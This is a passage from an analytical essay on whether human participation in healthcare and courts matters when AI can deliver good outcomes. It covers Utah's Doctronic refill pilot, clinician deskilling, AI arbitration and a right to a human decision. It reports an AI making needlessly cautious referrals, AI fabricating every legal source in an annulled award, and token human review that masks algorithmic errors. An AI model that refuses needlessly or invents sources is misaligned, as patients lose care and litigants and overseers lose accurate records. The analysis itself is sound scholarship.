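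Residents on both floors had much the same comforts, and the floors differed mainly in who was in charge of those comforts. This is close to an outcome-matched comparison, except that Langer and Rodin matched what residents received and let their health vary. The experiment therefore tests whether participation helps produce health, but it can't show that participation is part of health.

After three weeks, ratings by nurses and others suggested that 93 per cent of fourth-floor residents had improved and that 71 per cent of second-floor residents had become more debilitated. Eighteen months after the experiment, 7 of 47 fourth-floor residents had died (15 per cent), compared with 13 of 44 second-floor residents (30 per cent). Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) reports that nearly every introductory psychology course teaches the study, and attributes the difference in deaths to the plants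 and the choices.

Rodin and Langer first reported the difference in deaths as statistically significant, but in 1978 the journal published a correction because they had made a calculation error. The difference actually missed the usual 5 per cent threshold. A standard comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.09, which means that if responsibility had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven.

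Even this figure is generous, because it treats the 91 residents as if Langer and Rodin had assigned each of them separately, when they assigned two whole floors. A flu outbreak or an unusually attentive night nurse on one floor would have affected everyone who lived there, and no calculation can separate the effect of the floor from the effect of the message. Each floor's nurses also rated its residents, so stricter nurses on the second floor could explain part of the difference in ratings. The World Database of Happiness lists only 45 respondents for the happiness measure, with 51 per cent not responding.

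It is also unclear which part of the intervention would have helped, since residents on the fourth floor got a speech, some choices and a plant all at once. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* describes a later experiment with 14 residents in each group. That experiment also combined a message about responsibility with real opportunities to exercise control, so it could not separate the effect of being told that one is in charge from the effect of exercising control.

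If the effect is real, the residents' participation is a means to better health, and a machine that watered the plants more reliably would remove what helped. An AI that aimed only at the residents' health would therefore have a good reason to leave the watering to them, unless it found a drug that worked as well.

### Visits from students

In another experiment published in 1976, the psychologist Richard Schulz tested whether old people benefit from control or only from knowing what will happen. He randomly assigned about forty residents of a retirement home to four groups, and students visited three of the groups over two months. The first group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. The students told the second group in advance when they would come, and visited the third without warning.

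Residents who controlled the visits did better on measures of health, mood and activity than those who had surprise visits or none. But residents who only knew when a visitor was coming did just as well. This is a problem for anyone who uses the nursing-home studies to defend participation, because an AI could easily provide a reliable timetable without residents having to do anything.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents two to three and a half years after the visits ended. Those who had controlled or predicted their visits had declined sharply in health and in what the researchers called zest for life, while the other two groups had stayed about the same. With about ten people in each group, a few bad illnesses could account for much of this. One explanation is that the students gave these residents something to look forward to and then took it away. The fourth-floor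 residents in Connecticut kept whatever they had gained, perhaps because it depended on their own actions rather than on visitors who would leave at the end of term. If so, people who depend on an AI for care may risk a similar decline if a company closes or a government ends a programme, even if the care is good.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing something close to care without a doctor. Since January 2026, an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic has handled renewals for 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about her medicines and medical history, and looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then sends the renewal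 to a local pharmacy or refers her to one of the company's doctors. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it cannot start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan.

So far the autonomy is mostly planned. In the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, Doctronic will check a 10 per cent sample, and in the third it will check cases at random. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. In July the company expected to move to full automation soon, but in October *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described the state as intending to reduce human oversight if the system met its safety thresholds.

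Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. The first doctor to review the 72 agreed with about 65 and wanted more information about the rest. After a second doctor reviewed those, about two remained that neither doctor would have renewed on the information available. The doctors thought about nine of the 28 referrals were overly cautious. The AI therefore delayed a patient unnecessarily about four times as often as it recommended a renewal that both doctors questioned.

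However, the doctors work for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information the chatbot had gathered. If it had failed to ask about something important, they might not have noticed. Yesil also points out that agreement with doctors does not prove that patients avoid harm over time.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and possible drug interactions at each refill, and that patients who skip this may stay on outdated treatment for years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. The office added in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that human practice often falls short of what the board describes. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues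 of refill requests with only a limited look at each patient, and pharmacists in most states can issue some emergency refills from the dispensing record alone. But the office accepts that a patient's history matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats.

The pilot aims to remove the doctor, which may leave the patient with more to do. A doctor who sees her in person might notice a swollen ankle that she hasn't mentioned, but with the chatbot she has to type it in. The office warns that patients may not volunteer a recent pregnancy or a new kidney disease. For several drugs that reduce clotting, it wants the chatbot to ask before each refill about unusual bruising, blood in the urine and planned operations, and to refer anyone who answers yes. Nobody would miss this kind of participation for its own sake, because it is only a means to safe treatment, and a cheap blood test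 or a sensor could make much of it unnecessary.

### When people make the result worse

Doctors and patients do not always improve the result by taking part, but in breast screening doctors seem to do well with AI. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, in which 105,934 women had either standard screening, with two readings of each mammogram, or screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. The women's part in the screening was the same in both groups, which fits Tasioulas's view that patients mostly want an accurate diagnosis, whoever makes it.

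In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors made open-ended diagnoses from written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, scored 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 92. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI did help doctors. In one, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. In the other, published in 2026, doctors made better diagnoses with AI, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

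Doctors don't always recognise good advice from AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly unaided and 82.6 per cent with a language model. The model's help corrected nearly five answers for every one it spoiled. But when a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor took its advice only 64 per cent of the time. Doctors can also trust a model too much. Sánchez reports that people reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Anyone who wants to keep doctors because they improve results therefore has to show that they catch more errors than they introduce, which becomes harder as the models improve.

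GPT-4's 92 per cent came from written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patients, asked them questions and put the relevant facts into a page or two. A model working alone with a real patient would have to get those facts from her or from a machine that examines her, so the result does not mean that the model could do without people.

Patients who use AI without a doctor also have to decide which answers to trust. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) had ten laypeople and five doctors rate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kind of questions patients ask. The doctors saw clear differences between the models, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Among ChatGPT's answers, those the doctors judged more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. The laypeople were few and mostly young, but if others are like them,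 patients choosing their own AI won't reliably pick the best one.

### Doctors who lose their skills

AI that helps doctors may also make them worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Researchers measure performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced an AI that points out adenomas on the screen. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the detection rate in examinations without the AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

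Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns that other factors may have influenced the result. For example, the clinics may have had different patients or busier doctors in the later period.

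A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
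|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, and neither group did significantly worse after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. But the less experienced doctors had gained about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The trial would also have missed a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

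Even if the Polish doctors did lose skill, it doesn't follow that patients were worse off. A student's skill is the purpose of her studies, but a doctor has her skill for the sake of someone else. If AI is available for a share *a* of examinations and finds adenomas in *d* per cent of them, the detection rate for all patients is

*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × 22.4.

Patients as a group are better off than before if this is more than 28.4. If the AI is available for 95 per cent of examinations, *d* has to be only 28.7, so a tiny improvement makes up for the lost skill. If it is available for half of them, *d* has to be 34.4.

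AI reaches these figures in some studies but not in others. In one randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, it raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, which would be more than enough. *Relying on AI in Colonoscopies May Erode Clinicians' Skills* (2025) reports that detection with AI in the Polish study was not significantly higher than before AI was introduced. Those patients may have gained little when the AI was on and lost out when it was off. A higher detection rate also does not necessarily mean better health. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that nobody yet knows whether finding more very small polyps prevents deaths from cancer.

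The loss of skill matters most to patients if the AI fails, or if they rely on doctors to notice its mistakes. Utah plans to reduce its checks on Doctronic gradually. A doctor who reviews one renewal in ten will see fewer cases than she does now, and her review protects patients only while she can recognise a bad renewal.

### People who have no doctor

Someone who thinks that only results matter can fairly object that this discussion compares AI with a good doctor, whom many people don't have. The Utah office cites an estimate that 22.1 per cent of the state's adults have no primary care provider. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. A woman in rural Utah who runs out of blood-pressure tablets on a Friday may have to choose between the chatbot and no tablets. It would be strange to tell her that her treatment lacks something because no doctor was involved.

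The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also cites research that links failure to take prescribed medicine with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, says that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. If the same share applied to the deaths, about 37,500 a year would be linked to that difficulty, although some of these people couldn't afford the medicine and others would have died anyway. Utah has approved a second pilot, for psychiatric drugs. The office says that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care.

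The Utah results allow a rough estimate of how harmful the AI's mistakes would have to be to outweigh this benefit. For every 100 requests, the AI recommends 72 renewals, of which about 70 are appropriate and two are doubtful. Suppose that one in five of the patients with an appropriate renewal would otherwise have gone without their medicine. The AI then prevents 14 interruptions of treatment and makes two doubtful renewals, so it does more good than harm unless a doubtful renewal is at least seven times as harmful as an interruption. That seems unlikely for most blood-pressure tablets but quite possible for flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can also cause dangerous ones. The office has proposed taking flecainide off the list.

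The one-in-five figure is a guess, and the state doesn't yet have a better one. About three months into the pilot, the office reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most measurements of benefits for later phases. Some patients may already have a doctor and use the chatbot because it is quicker.

People who defend participation for its own sake can accept all of this, since they claim only that AI care falls short of the best conceivable care. But the argument raises a problem for definitions like Huber's, which treat self-management as part of health. Managing one's own health takes time, money and a clear head, and sick people often have little of any of these. A health service that adopts such a definition may place the heaviest demands on the patients least able to meet them. Those patients would benefit from an AI that kept them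 well without requiring them to manage their own care.

### Choosing what to be treated for

The patient's participation is hardest to remove when there is more than one way to be well. Take an 80-year-old man whose irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. A blood thinner would lower that risk but make a fall much more dangerous, and he spends every autumn on a ladder picking apples. An AI could estimate both risks better than his doctor. But Boorse's definition doesn't specify how to weigh a lower risk of stroke against continuing to pick apples, while on Nordenfelt's the answer depends on the man's vital goals. If he has never had to compare those goals, he may need to think about them before there is an answer to give, and his participation then has a target-setting role.

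An AI with years of information about him might predict his decision, which would be useful if he were unconscious and doctors and relatives had to guess what he would want. But while he is awake, even a doctor who is certain he will accept the drug has to ask him, because he is entitled to refuse it.

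## Justice: people judged by a machine

Courts impose their decisions on people who often think them wrong. A convicted robber can't refuse his prison sentence the way a patient with an irregular heartbeat can refuse a blood thinner, and whoever loses a lawsuit has to pay even if she disagrees with the judge. Courts usually offer these people a hearing, reasons and a judge whose name they know. An AI court could offer some of this too. It is harder to say whether the parts it couldn't offer would matter if its decisions were correct.

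### Who makes the final decision

In the best-documented uses of AI to decide legal disputes, software drafts the decision and a person issues it. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit, provides arbitration, in which two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. In November 2025 it launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Both sides have to opt in. They submit their arguments and evidence and check the software's summaries. The software then analyses the main issues and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues.

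The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page reports that cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the human arbitrator makes the final decision and is responsible for catching mistakes. But the parties never see the software's draft, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed it.

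In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, he had dismissed a clinic's claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars against a public health authority because the clinic missed a deadline. AI had fabricated every legal source he cited. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. The arbitrator had issued the award in his own name, so formally a human made the final decision, but the judge held that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026). An award may survive if AI played only a minor part in it, according to Taylor Wessing (2026).

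The judge annulled the award even though he thought the deadline was valid, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, which also reports that he refused to treat an arbitrator's legal error as a ground for annulment. He gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). The new arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again, in which case the clinic will have gained only a decision made by a person.

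South African judges faced a similar problem in *FJL v TGO* (2026), where two parents disputed whether their children should stay at a private school. An acting judge had ruled for the mother in a judgment with about a dozen faulty citations, including five references to a case that does not exist. Three judges in Johannesburg heard the father's urgent appeal and made the final decision to let the children stay while he pursued the case further.

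One of the three, Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, though she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She wrote that if a machine had really decided the case, the father would have lost his constitutional right to a hearing before a court. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* explains that her remark does not bind other courts, because the outcome of the appeal did not depend on it.

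Courts objected to delegated judgment long before AI. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, the lawyer Dario Milo (2026) recalls that as a trainee in 1999 he wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award. The losing company took the matter to South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal, which upheld the award because the parties had agreed to an assistant. But the court added that an assistant may never take over the decision. Someone who agreed to have one person judge her case can complain if another person decides it, however able that person is. The rulings in Quebec and Johannesburg partly apply this old rule, and to that extent we can't learn from them whether there is anything special about machines.

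Senior judges disagree about how much a machine could decide openly. Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, argued in a lecture that the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026) published in August that the rule of law requires judges to resist autonomous decisions by machines unless the parties give fully informed consent. The High Court judge Joanna Smith sees scope for AI to decide traffic and parking disputes, as Janes (2026) reports in *Judge Says AI Could Be Used To Decide Simple Cases*. (Many articles describe Estonia as testing a robot judge for claims under 7,000 euros, but the Estonian Ministry of Justice denied in 2022 that it had any such project.)

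### The fairness gap

People tend to rate a machine's decision as less fair than the same decision by a human. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia measured this fairness gap in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), using two experiments with stories about John Smith, a 25-year-old. In one story, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on its lens. In another, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he faces five to fifteen years in prison for manslaughter after robbing a bank and waving a gun at a teller in poor health, who died of a heart attack. The decision always goes against John, who is denied the refund, denied bail and sentenced to the full fifteen years.

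The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether he could work out how much each factor had counted. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. In the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. Each participant read one version and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

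In the first experiment, with 1,710 Americans in September 2020, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing and an understandable decision each added about 0.3 points. One might expect people to mind a machine more when it sends a man to prison than when it examines a lens, but the gap did not differ significantly between the stories. The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 participants in March 2021, and found a gap of 0.58. Its regressions imply these average ratings:

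| | No hearing | Hearing | Hard to understand | Easy to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

If the two effects simply add up, an algorithm that offers both a hearing and an understandable decision scores about 4.4, the same as a human who offers neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". But a human who offers a hearing still scores well above an algorithm that offers one. The gap between human and algorithm is 0.52 points without hearings and 0.65 with them, and the change in the gap could easily be due to chance. Offsetting therefore works only where human courts give people very little, for instance where a judge decides bail from the file alone. An AI court could perhaps give every defendant an hour.

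Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had had a chance to speak. They then estimated how much of the fairness gap each belief explained. Accuracy accounted for 29 per cent, thoroughness for 27, understanding for 12 and the chance to speak for 2. If that is right, people object to robot judges mostly because they expect worse decisions from them. They would then value human judging mainly as a means to good decisions, and better machines would shrink the gap.

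The estimate depends on an assumption that the researchers describe as strong and impossible to verify. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may call it inaccurate for that reason, even just after reading in the story that it is highly accurate. About 30 per cent of the gap remains unexplained. It could reflect a belief that people should be judged by people, or only how strange the idea seemed in 2021.

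Participants also seem to have judged the result as well as the procedure. In the first experiment, they gave a fairness rating of about 4.4 to the algorithm that sentenced John to fifteen years for bank robbery, and 3.6 to the human arbitrator who refused him a refund for a camera. They probably thought John deserved his money back and had less sympathy for him in the robbery case. They were also judging somebody else's case, and a person on trial may care about other things.

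Explaining a decision may do more than holding a hearing to close the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate the fairness of decisions about a refugee who wants to move nearer to his sister, a mother who needs a daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree. Some participants learned only the outcome. Others also read that the decision followed the applicable regulations, or read the general rule. The rest read how the rule applied to the applicant, or what would have had to be different for the application to succeed. Reasons about the individual case raised fairness ratings more than general rules did. They raised ratings of machine decisions more than ratings of human ones, and in some cases effectively closed the gap.

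### Speaking after the decision

Hearings may raise fairness ratings because people hope to influence the result, or because they value being heard even if it doesn't change the result. The psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tried to separate these explanations in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 undergraduates a task with a production goal. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all.

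Students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest. But those who spoke afterwards, when it was too late to change the goal, still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. Psychologists call this benefit of speaking the voice effect. Feeling some control explained part of it. The usual explanation for the rest is that asking for someone's opinion acknowledges her as a member of the group whose view counts.

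On this explanation, being heard is valuable as acknowledgement, even when it changes nothing. Participants in the American experiments rated the algorithm as fairer when John had talked to it, and the benefit was not significantly smaller than with a human judge. It seems odd that a computer could provide acknowledgement, but the participants may have thought that John's words could change the algorithm's decision. People also apply social rules to computers out of habit, and rate a computer more kindly when they give the rating on that same computer.

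Lind and colleagues' result is also a warning about fairness ratings. A court that fixed every verdict in advance and then listened politely to the defendant would presumably do better in a survey than one that fixed its verdicts and listened to nobody. It would be no more just. (The effect has limits, since later research found that people who speak up and see that it has little influence can end up thinking the procedure less fair.)

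### A reviewer who barely looks

People seem satisfied with very little human involvement. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision was made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who considered the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Hermstrüwer (2026), writing under the same title, explains that the experiments also varied whether the human reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly. Adding a human removed the gap in perceived fairness between algorithmic and human decisions, even when the review was minimal. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people viewed joint decisions by humans and AI much as they viewed human ones.

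The human reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because people who expect courts to treat them badly have less faith that a reviewer would correct a machine's mistake in their favour.

Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 bail recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer corrects 50 of the mistakes but wrongly overturns 20 good recommendations, which leaves 70 wrong decisions. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each file corrects five and wrongly overturns none, which leaves 95. If the experiments are a guide, most people would consider the two systems about equally fair, though the hasty reviewer leaves 25 more people wrongly jailed or wrongly released. Nominal oversight may make a flawed algorithm look legitimate, a danger Chen and colleagues call "human-washing".

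Participants in these experiments could read how brief the review was, so they may not simply have been fooled. Perhaps they care less about a second opinion than about having someone in charge who can say no and take the blame, much as many people were willing to let an AI agent do their chores as long as they kept control. A better test would tell participants how often the reviewer changes a decision. If they still saw no gap when told it was one case in a thousand, it would be hard to argue that they value the reviewer's judgement.

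Someone who cares only about results might welcome a judge who spends thirty seconds reviewing the algorithm's decision. If the algorithm is better than human judges and people obey courts more readily when they think them fair, the brief review wins their cooperation while taking little of the judge's time. Most people who think human judgment is part of justice would object, because the defendant has received almost no human judgment. The public's contentment doesn't show that they are wrong, since people can be content with an injustice.

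### What a human judge can give a defendant

The arguments for human judges concern reasons, reciprocity and responsibility. The legal theorist Lon Fuller held that courts differ from other ways of settling disputes in that the person affected can present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in her favour. On this view, if machines cannot respond to reasons, they cannot serve as courts. In 2022 Chen and colleagues supported the doubt that machines can do so by pointing to a reading-comprehension system whose accuracy fell from over 75 per cent to 7 per cent when researchers added ungrammatical distractions to the text. Current language models, however, can answer a defendant's arguments point by point for as long as she likes, which few magistrates would do. The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its decision, as is sometimes true of judges.

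Tasioulas's point about reciprocity would still hold if models improved, because a machine will never stand trial itself. So would the argument from responsibility, which the philosopher Christine Susienka develops most fully in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). She assumes for the sake of argument that an AI always reaches the same conclusion as human experts, so her argument does not depend on its making mistakes. She holds that everyone is owed "recognition respect", the respect due to people because they are moral agents. When a court sends someone to prison for life, she says, this respect requires a human who understands what the sentence will do to that particular life, endorses the sentence and takes responsibility for it.

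Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and thinks an AI can't do it because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. If a machine sentenced everyone, it would treat them all alike, but nobody would have recognised any of them as an equal. Giving a human the power to override the machine may not be enough. Susienka expects such people would seldom use it, and quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

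Human judges often bear little of the moral weight of their decisions. A magistrate with sixty cases to hear in a morning may hardly look up. Susienka could reply that we rightly criticise the magistrate for this, whereas we can't ask a machine to do better at something it can't do at all. That is a fair answer, but a right to a human judge then guarantees only a chance of recognition, and some defendants would prefer the certainty of an accurate sentence.

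Susienka also exaggerates when she says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. If 30 of every 100 defendants with a certain record miss their trial, that is some reason to expect the next one to miss his, and judges who decide bail from experience reason the same way. A score computed from a defendant's postcode leaves out most of what matters about him, but a language model that has read his whole file and questioned him for an hour takes much more of it into account.

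Her argument about what happens to the judges is harder to answer. People who have to apply a law in particular cases keep asking whether it is a good one, and this could be lost even if a machine applied today's law exactly as judges do. A judge who has imposed the same mandatory sentence on forty young men may start to say publicly that it is too long. Human judging therefore helps a society decide what sentences ought to be. A machine could report patterns in its own decisions, but people who never had to impose the sentences might find the report easy to ignore. Judges can keep playing this role only if they decide some cases themselves, though perhaps not every case.

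### Accuracy, noise and access

Human judges also often disagree with one another. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical. They describe a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges read the same 16 imaginary cases. The judges all agreed on whether to send the offender to prison in only three cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average. An algorithm that gives the same answer to the same facts has no noise in this sense.

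Machines may also predict better than judges. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated from New York bail records that judges who followed an algorithm could jail about 42 per cent fewer defendants before trial without an increase in crime. Actual reforms have achieved much less. When Kentucky required judges to consult risk scores, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Someone who thinks the scores were right may see that return to old habits as a reason to remove the judges.

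The law professor Eugene Volokh makes the most direct case for AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposes a test in which a panel of experts compares a computer's work with that of several average human professionals. If the computer does at least as well as the average human, he thinks we should accept it, however it produces the result. For judges, the panel would assess how persuasive the written opinions are. Volokh doesn't ask whether AI judges are perfectly fair, "only whether they are at least as fair ...".

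Consistency is less valuable if a machine keeps making the same mistakes. Susienka recounts that COMPAS, a program American courts have used to predict reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants, and wrongly rated White defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms. A biased program can harm people across the whole country, rather than only those in one judge's courtroom. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* also warns of threats to judicial independence and the separation of powers. With an AI judiciary, a government that wanted harsher sentences might only have to change one model instead of persuading or replacing hundreds of judges.

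### John's sentence and John's camera

The sentencing story tests how much noise in sentencing matters. Suppose judges would give John nine years on average for the teller's death, with a standard deviation of two years. About one judge in six would give him more than eleven years. An AI that always gave nine would spare him that risk and would give the same sentence to anyone else who had done exactly the same thing.

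But courts can reduce noise without replacing judges. If four judges each chose a sentence independently and the court imposed the average, the standard deviation would fall to one year, and only about one panel in forty would give John more than eleven years. Guidelines are cheaper. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report that the expected difference between two American judges' sentences fell from 17 per cent of the average sentence to 11 per cent after federal guidelines took effect in the late 1980s. Noise is therefore a good argument against letting each judge rely on intuition alone, but it supports an AI judge only if these remedies cost too much or leave too much noise.

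Accuracy means less in sentencing than in a bail decision. A court that releases a man on bail eventually learns whether he came back for his trial, but no later event shows that nine years was the correct sentence for frightening a sick woman to death.

A prison sentence also condemns John on behalf of his fellow citizens, including the teller's family. If none of them has decided that he deserves it, it is harder to see who is condemning him. I expect many people to find this persuasive until they imagine being the defendant whose judge gives eleven years. Defenders of human sentencing must accept that some prisoners will serve longer than others for the same crime, though guidelines and panels can keep the difference small.

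The camera dispute is different because John and the retailer already agree that he gets his money back if a smudge discolours his photographs. Nobody condemns anyone, and a machine that examined the lens correctly would seem to do everything John wants from a judge.

Cost matters more, because it can keep people from bringing a claim at all. Suppose that bringing a claim before a human costs John $400 in fees and lost wages, that he has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and that he can't recover his costs. A claim for less than about $667 isn't worth bringing. If costs fell by 40 per cent, in line with the savings the American Arbitration Association reports, the threshold would fall to $400. If a fully automated decision cost him $20, it would fall to about $33. Insisting on a human judge to protect John's dignity would therefore leave him with no judgment at all on a claim between $33 and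 $400.

Even so, small claims need some protection. In the story, John has to go to arbitration because the terms he accepted when he bought the camera require it. A retailer could use the same kind of terms to send customers to an AI arbitrator it had chosen. Clicking "accept" is hardly the fully informed consent that Vos wants. But a human arbitrator chosen by the retailer would be no better, so John needs an independent arbitrator and a way to challenge mistakes.

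### A right to a human decision

In *The Lyceum Project* (2024), Tasioulas and the political scientist Josiah Ober propose a qualified right to a human decision. Other considerations can limit this right, so supporting it doesn't commit anyone to human judges for parking fines. Their wider argument draws on Aristotle's view that people flourish by reasoning together in a self-governing community. Susienka defends a similar right for at least some high-stakes decisions and wants public deliberation to settle which ones.

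The legal scholar Aziz Huq is more sceptical. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines arguments from accuracy, participation, individual treatment and wider social effects, and concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". That would help John with his camera but would not satisfy Susienka, who would have the same complaint even if the machine were perfectly calibrated.

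European law already contains a weaker right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on people's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

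Article 22 is in some ways broader than a right to a human judge, because it also covers banks and employers. But it does not apply to John's manslaughter sentence, since a separate directive governs criminal justice. That directive lets national law authorise fully automated decisions if the person can obtain human intervention. A European country could also pass a law allowing automated judgments in small claims, with suitable safeguards.

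The biggest difference is that a right to a human decision, as Susienka understands it, requires a person to make the decision and take responsibility for it, while Article 22 requires only that the decision not be based "solely" on automated processing. A company might try to satisfy Article 22 with a thirty-second human review. European data protection authorities have said that a token review is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally makes the final decision. By the same reasoning, a ruling drafted by a machine might not count as a human decision just because a judge signed it.

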